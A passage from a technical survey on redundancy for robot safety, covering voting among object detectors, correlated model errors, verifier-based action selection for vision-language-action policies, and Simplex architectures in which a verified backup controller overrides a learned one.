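Nagao and Machida recommend extending a pair with the detector that has the lowest Cer_OD with both existing members, since a low value indicates different behaviour. But a weak detector's output also differs from that of every other detector. SSD, the worst of the seven detectors, has the lowest Cer_OD with five of the other six, so following the advice literally would often mean choosing it. It seems safer to use the two measures to shortlist combinations and then score the shortlist under the voting rule the robot will use.

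Nagao and Machida also tried varying the input by running YOLOv8n on up to five front cameras spaced 30 cm apart. Cov_OD rose from 0.806 to 0.903, but mAP fell under every rule, from 0.522 to 0.387 under the affirmative rule and 0.374 under the consensus rule. The drop probably has more to do with the matching than with the cameras. They scored every camera against the boxes in the centre camera's image and describe no correction for the change of viewpoint. If the cameras all point the same way, moving one 30 cm to the side shifts the box of a half-metre-wide pedestrian by 60% of its width at any distance. The IoU is then 0.25, and a correct detection counts as both a phantom and a miss. Placing each camera's detections on a common 3D map before matching them would avoid this.

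The simulation also limits how far the other figures carry over to real streets. The images come from one simulated town, and many probably show the same scene moments apart, so 2,000 images provide far fewer than 2,000 independent tests. The detectors' errors might overlap more or less on rendered streets than on real ones. Nagao and Machida note that they did not test more refined methods such as weighted box fusion, which averages the positions of matching boxes instead of only counting them.

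### What makes errors differ

Voting between identical copies of a model protects only against hardware faults, so any further benefit must come from differences in network design, training data, viewpoint or sensor type.

Nagao and Machida's figures allow a rough estimate of how shared errors vary with network design. For a pair of detectors, dividing 1 − Cov_OD by 1 − Cer_OD gives the proportion of the pair's errors that both detectors make. This is about 63% for YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, two versions of one design. It is 35% for RetinaNet and FCOS, which differ in design but use the same type of network to extract image features, and 22% for FCOS and SSD. A low proportion can also result from one detector reporting many phantoms that the other does not.

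In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) had earlier trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and, separately, photographs of animals and machines. They varied three sources of diversity between the paired networks, one at a time: the training images, the number of layers and the method of setting the initial weights. With the same training images, the networks' errors correlated at 0.71 on letters and about 0.74 on photographs. Separate training images reduced this to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the layers or the initial weights made almost no difference, though one extra layer is a much smaller change than replacing YOLOv8n with FCOS.

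The networks trained on separate images were also less accurate, at about 90% instead of 91% on letters and 66% instead of 72% on photographs. At these accuracies, their lower correlation brings no net benefit. By the formula for correlated misses in the previous section, both networks fail on about 6.5% of letters either way, and on about 26% of photographs instead of 22%.

Gottschalk and colleagues also split the test images into eight equal groups by the networks' uncertainty. In the most uncertain group, the correlation dropped to about 0.25, still too high for independence. In the most confident groups it was close to 1, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other nearly always was too. This result probably rests on few errors, but it is a problem for any voter that relies on confident agreement.

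Training the networks to make different errors helped only a little. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty for repeating the other network's wrong answers. A strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3 but reduced average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty left the correlation at about 0.5 and raised the combined pair's accuracy by almost one percentage point from about 93.5%. They also trained five networks in the ordinary way, each 91% accurate. At least three of the five were right on 92% of letters, compared with the 99.4% expected if their errors had been independent.

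Using different viewpoints helped more. Five networks each viewed the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and their errors correlated at only about 0.24. Individual networks were right on 70% to 82% of the digits. At least three of the five were right on 82%, no better than the best single network, but choosing the class with the highest total probability across all five was right on 89%. Gottschalk and colleagues present these views as toy sensors and do not claim that the figures hold for cameras, radar and laser scanners. Physically different sensors might well have less correlated errors, unless one material or weather condition interferes with several of them. Another option is a second channel that engineers can verify, as in *Synergistic Simplex*.

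Small correlations matter even more when redundancy is used as proof of safety. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that showing directly that a car's perception is much safer than human drivers would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Under the same favourable assumptions, testing two independent channels separately would take about 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them raises this to about 37 billion. Showing that the correlation is low enough to ignore takes about as many images as testing the whole system directly. A builder may therefore improve perception through redundancy but be unable to prove by how much.

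### Giving some votes more weight

Voters can also give some models more weight than others. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) does this with three networks that classify traffic signs. It grades every possible misclassification by its danger. Reading a 30 km/h limit as 80 is severe, while mistaking a pedestrian crossing for a school crossing is harmless. Each network's weight is inversely proportional to its risk score, which counts a severe error ten times as much as a minor one. The weights are 0.573 for EfficientNetB0, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.126 for AlexNet.

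On 6,315 images of German signs, EfficientNetB0 alone and a simple majority vote each made 17 severe errors. Weighted soft voting, which multiplies each network's class probabilities by its weight and adds them up, made 11. On a second random split of the same data, the first two each made 16 and weighted soft voting made 14. Weighted soft voting was the best method both times, but only by six images and then two. Gao and colleagues also handicapped the majority vote by using AlexNet's answer when all three networks disagreed, even though AlexNet was the least accurate.

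Weighted hard voting, which counts only each network's chosen label, did not combine the models in practice, because EfficientNetB0 held more than half of the total weight and the other two networks could never outvote it. On the second split, the method's results matched those of EfficientNetB0 alone. Soft voting avoids this problem because two networks with high confidence can outvote a third with low confidence, even if their weights are smaller.

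Gao and colleagues report much larger gains under attack, when someone makes small changes to the pixels to mislead the networks. In one strong attack, AlexNet made 539 severe errors, the majority vote 338 and weighted soft voting 48. Comparing with AlexNet exaggerates the gain, since EfficientNetB0 alone made 118. The comparison with EfficientNetB0 is also doubtful, because weighted hard voting should have reproduced that network's result but made only 62 severe errors. The combined system and the single network therefore probably received differently altered images. If so, weighted soft voting's 48 errors should be compared with 62, not 118.

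### Do better models share more errors?

If better models also make more similar errors, voting will become less useful as models improve. The evidence so far comes mainly from language models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduced a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond chance, and found that this overlap increases with capability. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that two models both answered incorrectly. The models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one dataset, where random choice would give 13%, and 60% on another. Agreement was higher between more accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture.

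Using models from different developers reduces the overlap in their errors but does not remove it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found error correlations of about 0.65 among 15 small models that estimated quantities, after limiting the influence of extreme values. It found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families.

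*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a gap similar to the one between Cov_OD and the voted scores. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

A combination of models can become more reliable even as their errors become more similar, if those errors also become rarer. Suppose two models improve from a 10% to a 5% error rate while the correlation between their errors doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. The rate at which both are wrong still falls, from 3.7% to 3.1%. But the second model now prevents only 38% of the first model's errors, down from 63%.

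None of these studies tested object detectors, so it isn't clear that the trend applies to robot perception. It may, because many vision systems start from the same few pretrained networks. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, adapted several such networks to four image datasets and found that the choice of network affected error rates similarly on all four. For example, classifiers built on VGG networks made fewer errors than those built on ResNet on every dataset. This indicates that a pretrained network's weaknesses carry over to the models built on it, but it doesn't show that those models fail on the same images. The samples were also small, with 500 test images per dataset.

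### From detection scores to collisions

A detection score counts a missed car at the far end of the street the same as a missed pedestrian just ahead, so a better score need not mean fewer collisions. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (Wen, Rodrigues de Mendonça Neto et al., 2024) examined driving itself. Its system with three perception models tolerated one compromised model, and it delayed collisions as long as at least one model was healthy. A single compromised model is a favourable case for voting, because the other two can outvote it. The black pallet is harder because all three models tend to miss it. Delaying a collision also helps only if something uses the extra time. A later study, *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça et al.), explored using it to restore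 compromised models so that healthy ones stay in the majority.

Collisions are too rare for small driving studies to compare perception systems reliably. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), which is about where in an image to run a detector rather than about voting, tested each of its perception systems on 465 simulated drives. For each system, between two and eight drives ended in a collision that braking could have prevented. The study concludes that the experiment describes braking behaviour, not driving safety. If a single detector had the highest of these collision rates and voting halved it, a standard sample-size calculation shows that each system would need about 2,700 drives for an 80% chance of showing a significant difference.

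Braking mistakes are more frequent. In the same drives, the study did find significant differences in how often the car failed to brake when it had to and how often it braked hard unnecessarily. Counting these mistakes would also show whether an affirmative vote prevents more missed stops than a single detector, and how many unnecessary stops it adds.

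## Can several policies or sampled actions yield one more reliable command?

Combining several proposed actions usually raises the share of tasks a robot completes, as long as the method picks one proposal or averages only those that belong to the same plan. The main studies measured task success, so they don't show whether dangerous failures also become rarer. Actions are harder to vote on than detections. They are continuous, so two policies almost never propose exactly the same one, and several quite different actions can be right.

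### Averaging left and right

Suppose a pallet 1.2 m wide stands in the middle of a broad aisle, and the warehouse robot is 0.6 m wide. To clear the pallet, the robot's centre must pass at least 0.9 m from the pallet's centre. One policy proposes passing 1 m to the left and another 1 m to the right. Both proposals are safe, but their average is 0 m, which takes the robot into the pallet. Adding more policies hardly helps, because even if nine out of ten choose left, the average is 0.8 m to the left and the robot still clips the pallet by 10 cm.

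The voter could instead count votes for each side and then average only the proposals on the winning side. This works for one pallet but becomes harder with more obstacles. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026) explains that a path on the left can't be deformed into one on the right without crossing the obstacle, so each obstacle doubles the number of distinct routes. Four obstacles give 16 routes, and three policies could easily choose three different ones. The robot must also stick to its choice, because if it votes again every half second and the result alternates between left and right, it will still drive at the pallet.

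The same problem arises when a single policy learns from mixed demonstrations. *RoCUS* (2020) notes that training on squared error pushes the prediction towards the average of left and right, which leads to a head-on collision. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot learned to push a block around an obstacle from 100 demonstrations, half on each side. With conventional imitation learning, it pushed the block forward into the obstacle. *ElevateHead* (2026) measured the effect in a two-dimensional test with two ways past an obstacle. Policies that sample one action succeeded 72 percentage points more often (95% interval 32 to 93) than a policy trained to output an average. The gap disappeared when the average path also reached the goal, so averaging is a reasonable way to combine small variations of one plan.

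### Voting among successive predictions

One policy can supply several votes by itself. If a VLA predicts eight actions per call and the robot calls it at every step, there are eight predictions for the current moment, one from the newest image and seven from earlier images. Lin, Taherin and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Model Optimization for Real-Time Robotic Manipulation*, combine them in a system called VOTE:

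1. Calculate the cosine similarity between the newest prediction and each of the eight. This compares the directions of two actions and ignores their size.
2. Put the predictions with a similarity above 0.5, which means within 60 degrees of the newest, in one group and the rest in another.
3. Execute the average of the larger group. In a tie, the group that differs from the newest prediction wins.

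The rule separates a path that steers 45 degrees left from one that steers 45 degrees right, because they are 90 degrees apart. If the paths steer only 25 degrees to either side, they are 50 degrees apart, and the rule may average them into a straight line. The rule also doesn't check whether the predictions that differ from the newest one agree with each other.

Old predictions can also delay a reaction. Suppose a person steps out and the newest prediction swerves sharply. The seven older predictions are still the majority, so the robot doesn't swerve until four steps later, when five of the eight predictions come from images that show the person. At 78 ms per step, the time that Lin and colleagues report for one call on a workstation GPU, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 62 cm in those four steps. If the newest prediction instead slows the robot from 2 m/s to 0.2 m/s without turning, all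 eight predictions point the same way, so the rule averages them all and the robot slows only to about 1.8 m/s. These examples apply the rule to a vehicle, but Lin and colleagues used it on robot arms, whose actions also include rotation and the gripper.

The vote was tested only in simulation. On a simulated WidowX arm, with 24 trials on each of four tasks, the policy succeeded 24.0% of the time without combining predictions, 53.2% with a plain average of all of them, and 58.3% with the vote. The vote's lead over the plain average is about five successes in 96 trials, which could easily be chance. Averaged over this and two other test settings, the success rates were 47.1%, 61.6% and 64.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from using the older predictions at all, probably because successive predictions usually follow the same plan.

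Lin and colleagues did not time the vote separately, but comparing eight short vectors takes very little computation. Most of the added computation comes from calling the model at every step instead of once every eight. On a Jetson Orin, a computer small enough for a robot to carry, each call took 346 ms, which allows fewer than three steps a second.

### Routing each step to one policy

A robot with several policies can avoid mixing their actions by letting one policy act at a time. In *SWAP*, Das, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) train a critic to make that choice. They first ran three VLAs from Physical Intelligence (π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST) and, for each task, kept ten successful and ten failed runs per policy, 180 runs in total. From these runs, the critic learned to estimate how well the task would go if a given policy took over at a given moment. Before each chunk of actions, it scores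 all three policies from the camera images and the instruction. The robot then calls only the policy with the highest score and executes its chunk.

On a real Franka arm, with ten trials on each of three tasks, routing succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. The best single policy, π0-FAST, succeeded in 19. The gap is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.002, Fisher's exact test). Picking the best policy for each task in advance would have given 20 successes, and switching at random also gave 20. Das and colleagues suggest that random switching helps because it replaces a policy that has become stuck, whereas a single policy often hovers until time runs out. The comparison somewhat favours routing, because the critic had learned from 60 runs of each task while two of the policies had no training on these tasks. In a later test, they retrained all three policies on the tasks and added unfamiliar objects to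 the scene. Routing then succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and the best single policy in 7.

Routing did worse in simulation when conditions changed. On LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark with altered scenes, routing among five policies succeeded 62.65% of the time, against 80.8% for the best of the five. The critic favoured π0, which was the strongest policy in the original scenes but only fourth in the altered ones. Removing π0 raised the success rate to 70.65%. With two policies, routing succeeded 89% of the time, against 92% for the better one. A router can therefore be less reliable than its best policy if the ranking of the policies changes after training.

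Random switching among the five policies succeeded only 2.7% of the time, although four of them each succeeded in more than half of the trials when used alone. Das and colleagues attribute this to incompatible behaviour between the policies, much like a robot that keeps changing its mind about which side of a pallet to pass.

The delay that routing adds was not measured. Routing requires no extra calls to the policies, but the critic needs the output of a vision-language model with about three billion parameters before every chunk, so the delay is unlikely to be negligible on a small onboard computer. The robot must also keep all the policies available.

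### Sampling several actions and choosing one

Many VLAs generate an action chunk from random noise, so running the same model again on the same images gives a different chunk. A second model, the verifier, can score these candidates so that the robot executes the one with the highest score.

*RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) starts with five candidates. It decides by majority vote whether to open or close the gripper. For position and rotation, it fits a bell curve to the five candidates and draws 16 new ones from it, which is faster than calling the VLA 16 times. A verifier with seven billion parameters then picks one. In the pallet example, if three candidates pass 1 m to the left and two pass 1 m to the right, the fitted curve is centred near the middle. About 60% of the new candidates would then hit the pallet, even though none of the original five did, and the verifier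 would have to reject them.

Kwok and colleagues train their verifier to prefer actions close to the one a human demonstrator took, and *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) similarly scores candidates by their closeness to recorded successful actions. If the demonstrator passed an obstacle on the left, such a verifier may give a lower score to a safe path on the right.

In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train a small verifier on the robot's own results. They run π0.5 100 times on each simulated task and label every action in a run by whether the run succeeded. The verifier learns to predict that outcome from the current images, the robot's state, recent history and the proposed actions. At each decision, it chooses between two candidates.

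*DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also learns from final outcomes but gives more weight to moments when the candidates differ widely and the choice between them matters more, such as just before a grasp.

All three groups tested their methods on real arms:

| Method | Trials per method | Policy alone | With verifier | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues, WidowX | 40 (4 tasks) | 35% | 60% | About 650 ms for 16 candidates, against 130–150 ms for one call |
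| Park and colleagues, Franka | 96 (4 tasks) | 58.3% | 71.9% | About 205 ms to sample 16 candidates, plus under 0.5 ms to score each |
| Hsieh and colleagues, Franka | 150 (3 tasks) | 44.7% | 67.3% | 718 ms against 681 ms, measured in simulation and including simulator time |

The gains in the table are averages over tasks. Hsieh and colleagues found significant improvements in placing a soft toy on a plate and a strawberry in a closet, but not in taking a cube out of a drawer (26 successes against 19 in 50 trials). Their gain in simulation was also much smaller, from 78.8% to 82.3% over 600 runs, and could be due to chance if the runs are independent. Picking one of the two candidates at random gave 77.5%, so extra samples don't help without a good way to choose between them.

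Hsieh and colleagues also had two larger models, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, choose between the candidates. Neither achieved a higher average success rate than the small verifier. A typical decision took 27.7 seconds with GPT-5 and 7.4 seconds with GPT-6 Astra.

### Shared blind spots

Drawing more samples from one policy, like running one detector repeatedly, can't correct an error it makes every time. If the policy gives a safe action 30% of the time in some situation, the probability that at least one of 16 independent samples is safe is 99.7%. If it gives one only 5% of the time, the probability falls to 56%, and if it never reacts to a black pallet, the probability is zero however many samples the robot draws. In Park and colleagues' kitchen simulation, π0 always failed one navigation task, and none of the five selection methods they tested raised its success rate above 0%.

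Agreement between samples is weak evidence that they are right. Park and colleagues tested a method that picks the candidate most similar to the others, which is roughly a majority vote for continuous actions. On a benchmark of long tasks, π0 succeeded 83.5% of the time alone and 82.3% when this method chose among 32 candidates. With their own verifier, it succeeded 89.3% of the time.

The verifier may also miss what the policy misses. Hsieh and colleagues' verifier takes image features from the policy's own network as input, and Park and colleagues' takes only the policy's internal representation of each action. If the black pallet leaves no trace in these features, the verifier has no basis for rejecting a path through it. Weighting the training by disagreement could make this worse, because a policy that fails to detect the pallet will propose much the same action every time, and the method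 will then give that moment little weight. Wide disagreement can also serve as an alarm, but the alarm would miss this case for the same reason.

A flawed verifier can make a rare mistake common. Suppose 1 candidate action in 50 is dangerous but always gets the highest score. The policy alone would execute a dangerous action 2% of the time. With a verifier choosing among 16 candidates, the robot would do so 28% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the 16 is dangerous. Kwok and colleagues saw a milder form of this with an older verifier, V-GPS, whose chosen actions became less accurate once it had more than eight candidates. On their real arm, V-GPS succeeded 30% of the time, less often than the policy alone.

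As published, the router and the verifiers also always select a candidate, so if every candidate is bad, the robot executes the one with the best score. Making the robot stop when no candidate reaches a minimum score would address this, but it would also cause some unnecessary stops.

### Task success and dangerous failures

A robot can complete its task and still do something dangerous on the way, such as pressing too hard on a door. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) therefore sorts runs into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. *SafeStage* (2026) adds that a policy may break few safety rules simply because it rarely acts, or because it fails before reaching the risky part of the task.

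Raising the success rate can increase the number of safety violations. Suppose a policy breaks a safety limit in 15% of its successful runs and 5% of its failed ones. If it completes 60 of 100 tasks, there are 11 violations. If a verifier raises the number completed to 80 without changing either percentage, there are 13.

In tests, policies often break safety limits while completing a task successfully. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) examined 58 simulated tasks that at least three policies could complete, using limits such as a maximum force of 200 N. On 26 of them, even the policy with the fewest violations broke a limit in some of its successful runs. On one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke a limit. Policies that succeeded more often were generally safer in the pooled results, but within a single group of tasks, success rank only weakly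 predicted safety rank.

The real-robot results for SWAP and the three verifiers are success rates, which do not distinguish a dropped cube from a dangerous collision. Hsieh and colleagues' operator recorded when a person had to intervene, and publishing those counts separately would give a first indication of danger. Much larger tests would still be necessary, because even if none of their 150 trials with the verifier had involved a dangerous event, this would show with 95% confidence only that such events occur in fewer than about 2% of runs.

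## How does a verified backup controller contain a learned one?

Builders can keep a robot safe under a learned controller they know nothing about, provided that a simple, verified controller takes over while it can still prevent an accident. Lui Sha described this design, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues explain in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (2025) that engineers originally introduced it to upgrade control systems safely during operation. Unlike a robot that can only choose among learned proposals, a Simplex robot can fall back on the verified controller when all of them are bad.

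The architecture has three components. The primary controller does the robot's normal work and may be a learned policy such as a VLA. The backup controller is simpler and usually slower, and engineers have verified that it keeps the robot safe if it takes over in any of a known set of states, called the recoverable region. The decision module checks the robot's state at regular intervals and selects which controller's commands reach the motors. In the warehouse robot, a learned policy could steer through the aisles while the backup only brakes. Many papers call the primary the "advanced controller" and the backup the "baseline" or "safe" controller.

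### When the backup must take over

A robot can be unable to avoid a collision before it has hit anything. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that is two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour and can't brake in time. The recoverable region excludes such states, so the backup has to take over well before a collision is imminent.

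If the backup only brakes, the boundary of the region depends on the stopping distance. At speed v, with a total delay t and a deceleration a, this distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2a).

The warehouse robot drives at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². Suppose the total delay is 0.2 s, which covers the wait for the next check, the calculation and the response of the brakes. The robot travels 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m before it starts to slow down and another 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 m while braking. The backup must therefore take over when the nearest obstacle ahead is still 1.4 m away.

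This assumes that 2 m/s is the robot's top speed. At 1 m/s the formula gives 0.45 m, but the primary could use the 0.2 s to accelerate. With an acceleration of 2 m/s², the robot would reach 1.4 m/s in that time and need 0.73 m in total. The decision module has to use the larger figure because the primary's behavior isn't guaranteed.

More complicated robots have no such formula. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to check whether a state is recoverable. Engineers can calculate the set of recoverable states in advance, but this becomes intractable for robots with many state variables and often gives a set much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the decision module can simulate the backup controller from the current state for a limited time and check that the robot ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still or, for an aeroplane, flying a holding circle. Simulation works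 better when the surroundings change, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach.

### Why the robot stays safe

At each step, the decision module computes every state the robot could reach by the next step under the primary's command. If all of them lie in the recoverable region, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise, the robot carries out the backup's command.

The safety argument works by induction:

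1. The robot starts in the recoverable region.
2. Suppose it is in the region at some step. If the primary's command goes through, the next state is in the region because the decision module has checked this. If the backup acts, the next state is also in the region, because the definition of the region requires that the backup never leaves it.
3. The robot is therefore in the region at every later step. The region contains no unsafe states, so the robot is never in one.

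The argument assumes nothing about the primary controller, so it holds equally for a well-trained policy and for one that outputs random commands. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't need to repeat the verification when they change the primary, but that runtime assurance doesn't replace having some confidence in the primary's safety. In the formula for a monitor with a fallback, the proof corresponds to full detection coverage (c = 1) and a fallback that never fails (b = 0).

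Both values depend on several assumptions. For the warehouse robot, even modest violations lead to a collision if the backup takes over at exactly 1.4 m:

| Assumption | Example of a violation | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| The model of the robot is correct | A wet floor halves the braking to 1 m/s² | 1.4 m/s |
| The state estimate is correct | The measured distance is 10 cm too long | 0.6 m/s |
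| The backup acts in time | The total delay is 0.3 s | 0.9 m/s |
| Disturbances stay within their bounds | The floor slopes down by 5% | 1.0 m/s |

The calculation also assumes a stationary obstacle. If a person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the backup must take over at 2.6 m. Builders can add a margin for such cases, but the robot will then brake earlier even when nothing is wrong. Perception needs separate protection, because no reasonable margin helps if the learned detector misses a pallet altogether and the decision module treats the aisle as clear.

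### Returning control and combining modules

In the original Simplex design, the backup kept control until somebody re-enabled the primary, so a single override could end the mission. A single backup for an entire control stack is also very hard to verify. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) addresses both problems with a programming framework for robots and tests it on a surveillance drone.

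The decision module runs every Δ seconds and switches to the backup if any series of commands could take the drone out of the safe states within 2Δ. It has to look two periods ahead because the next check comes up to Δ later and the backup may need another Δ to act. The primary gets control back once the drone is in a smaller set of states, from which no commands could make it unsafe within 2Δ. The backup must be able to bring the drone into this smaller set in finite time, or the primary might never regain control.

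Desai and colleagues split the drone's software into three modules, each with its own primary, backup and decision module. One keeps the planned route clear of obstacles, another keeps the drone close to that route, and the third makes it land before the battery runs out. The battery module switches to its backup if, after the fastest possible discharge over the next 2Δ, the remaining charge might not be enough to land from the maximum height. It returns control to the primary only when the battery is more than 85% full. Each module's proof holds whatever the other modules do, so all three guarantees hold together if no two modules write to the same output. Desai and colleagues left to future work the case in which one module's switch requires another module to switch too.

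The drone flew about 1,500 km between random points in 104 hours of simulation. The obstacles were fixed and known in advance, and there was no wind. The backups took over and averted a potential failure 109 times, and the primaries were in control more than 96% of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the operating system didn't run the backup in time.

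If the 109 successful takeovers don't include the crashes, the fallback failed in 34 of 143 cases, or 24%. The proof rules out such failures only if the backup runs on schedule. Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, to prevent these crashes. They did not repeat the flights without the backups, so nobody knows how many crashes the design prevented. It prevented at most about three quarters of the crashes that would otherwise have happened, and probably fewer, because a worst-case check also triggers when the primary would have recovered.

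The protection also slowed the drone. It took 10 seconds to fly a short course with the primary controller alone, 14 seconds with the Simplex module and 24 seconds with the backup alone.

### Retraining the primary after an override

Once the primary regains control, it may drive at the same pallet again. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses overrides as training data. While the backup drives, the primary keeps proposing commands that the robot doesn't carry out. A simulation predicts the effect of each command, and the training algorithm heavily penalizes any that would have taken the robot out of the recoverable region.

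In 10,000 simulated runs of a small rover among 12 obstacles, the backup took over in 456 runs and was in control for 70,974 time steps. That is roughly 5% of all time steps if the runs were about as long as those in the later tests. Phan and colleagues then ran the primary by itself from 1,000 starting positions. After retraining, the number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

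A command counted as unrecoverable if the rover was no longer guaranteed to stop at least 20 cm from an obstacle, so the 100 unrecoverable commands are not a count of collisions. For the protected runs, Phan and colleagues rely on the safety proof and give no collision count, so we can't directly compare collisions with and without the backup. The obstacles also stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so the gain might be smaller in an unfamiliar building.

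The penalty was essential. On a simulated inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues also tried replacing each unrecoverable command with the backup's command and training only on the replacement. The resulting policies proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while policies trained with the penalty did so in none. Developers who train a policy behind a safety system should therefore make sure that training treats each intervention as a mistake, or the policy may never learn to avoid triggering interventions.

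### A backup that nobody has verified

For a robot with nonlinear dynamics, there may be no practical way to verify a backup in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking specific sequences of commands while the robot is running:

1. The primary proposes a command.
2. An unverified backup planner adds further commands that should bring the robot to safety afterwards.
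3. The decision module predicts the result of the whole sequence. If the robot would stay safe throughout and remain safe for ever after the last command, the module stores the sequence in place of the previous one.
4. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the previous sequence.
5. The robot carries out the next command in the stored sequence.

For the warehouse robot, a sequence might be to drive for another tenth of a second and then brake to a stop. If the next proposal fails the check, the robot performs the stored braking. Safety again follows by induction, because the module starts with a safe sequence and replaces it only with another safe one. The guarantee now depends entirely on the decision module and its model of the robot, so a wrong assumption about braking would be as dangerous as before.

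Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft that flew towards each other from the edge of a circle. The backup planner used neural networks designed to avoid collisions between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass 53 m apart, while adding the decision module kept all three at least 488 m apart, above the required 457 m. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone allowed a collision, while the decision module kept every pair just over 457 m apart. Each result comes from one simulated encounter, so the tests illustrate the proof but don't measure a failure rate.

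In another test, 12 simulated robots crossed a circle. The decision module fell back on its stored sequence ten times, and all the robots reached their targets without a collision. Mehmood and colleagues don't report what share of the time the robots followed stored commands.

Computing time limits the method. A laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, and the controllers made a decision every two seconds. At that rate, one processor could predict the paths of 15 aircraft only about seven seconds ahead between decisions. Slower checks force an aircraft to follow old commands more often, but they don't make it unsafe.

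### Enlarging the recoverable region

Engineers can usually verify only part of the region from which the backup can recover. No algorithm can calculate exactly which states a robot might reach in every case, so verification tools overestimate the set. If the overestimate includes an unsafe state, the tool can't confirm that the starting state is recoverable, even if the backup could recover from it. The robot then switches to the backup unnecessarily.

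Maderbacher and colleagues extend the known region while the robot is in use. When the primary proposes a command that leads outside the known region, their method analyses what the backup would do from the new state. If the backup would provably stay safe, the method adds the new state, and the states that follow from it, to the region. If the backup would fail, the method searches for a patch, a short series of commands that provably leads back into the known region, and adds it to the backup.

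In one example, a single quantity x must stay between −3 and 8, while the primary tries to keep it as high as possible. The initial verified region runs from −1 to 2. When the primary proposes moving to 4, the analysis shows that the existing backup can recover from there, so the region grows to 4. From 6, the backup would let x keep rising past the limit, but a patch of two "down" commands brings it back to 4. After one more repair, the region reaches 8. The primary can then use the full permitted range above −1, and each addition to the region has its own proof.

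At 2 m/s and 1.2 m from a pallet, the warehouse robot can no longer brake in time, but a patch that steers it into an empty lane might still work, provided the robot knows the lane is empty. Because the analysis may take longer than the robot has to act, Maderbacher and colleagues suggest that in such cases the robot switch to the backup as usual and run the analysis later, so that the larger region is available next time.

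### Separating memory and processor time

The drone's 34 crashes happened because a correct backup didn't get enough processor time. A neural network can cause this shortage on any computer it shares with the backup, because the two compete for processor cores, caches and memory bandwidth. Networks usually run on Linux with large third-party software libraries, and if memory is shared, a bug or an intruder there could overwrite the decision module's data. A primary controller with direct access to the motors could also keep sending commands after the decision module had switched it off.

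Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, split a single chip into two sides with a hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware and gives each operating system its own memory and processor cores. The network runs on one side, and the backup, the decision module and the connection to the motors are on the other. This saves the weight and power of a second computer, but a chip failure or a hypervisor fault could still disable both sides.

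The first test system was an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor balances it. The backup and decision module ran on a real-time operating system. Every 2 ms, the module checked whether the pole was still in the recoverable region and whether the network had delivered a new command, so a network that crashed or responded late would also trigger the backup. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest complete cycle, including the network, took 3.98 ms, just inside the 4 ms limit. In the demonstration, a strong push drove the pole towards instability while the network was in control. The backup steadied the pole and returned control to the network.

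The induction argument doesn't strictly cover this pendulum. To save computing time, Nesti and colleagues checked the pole's current state instead of the state the next command would produce. A single bad command could therefore carry the pole out of the region before the module detected it. They considered this acceptable because their estimate of the region was conservative and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

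The second system was a rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s that drove along a laboratory corridor. Its backup used only a laser scanner and divided the space around the rover into three zones. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, one in the middle zone limited it to 1 m/s, and one in the inner zone stopped the rover until a person released it. Like a safety filter, limiting the speed corrects the network's command instead of replacing it. Nesti and colleagues chose the two speed limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor.

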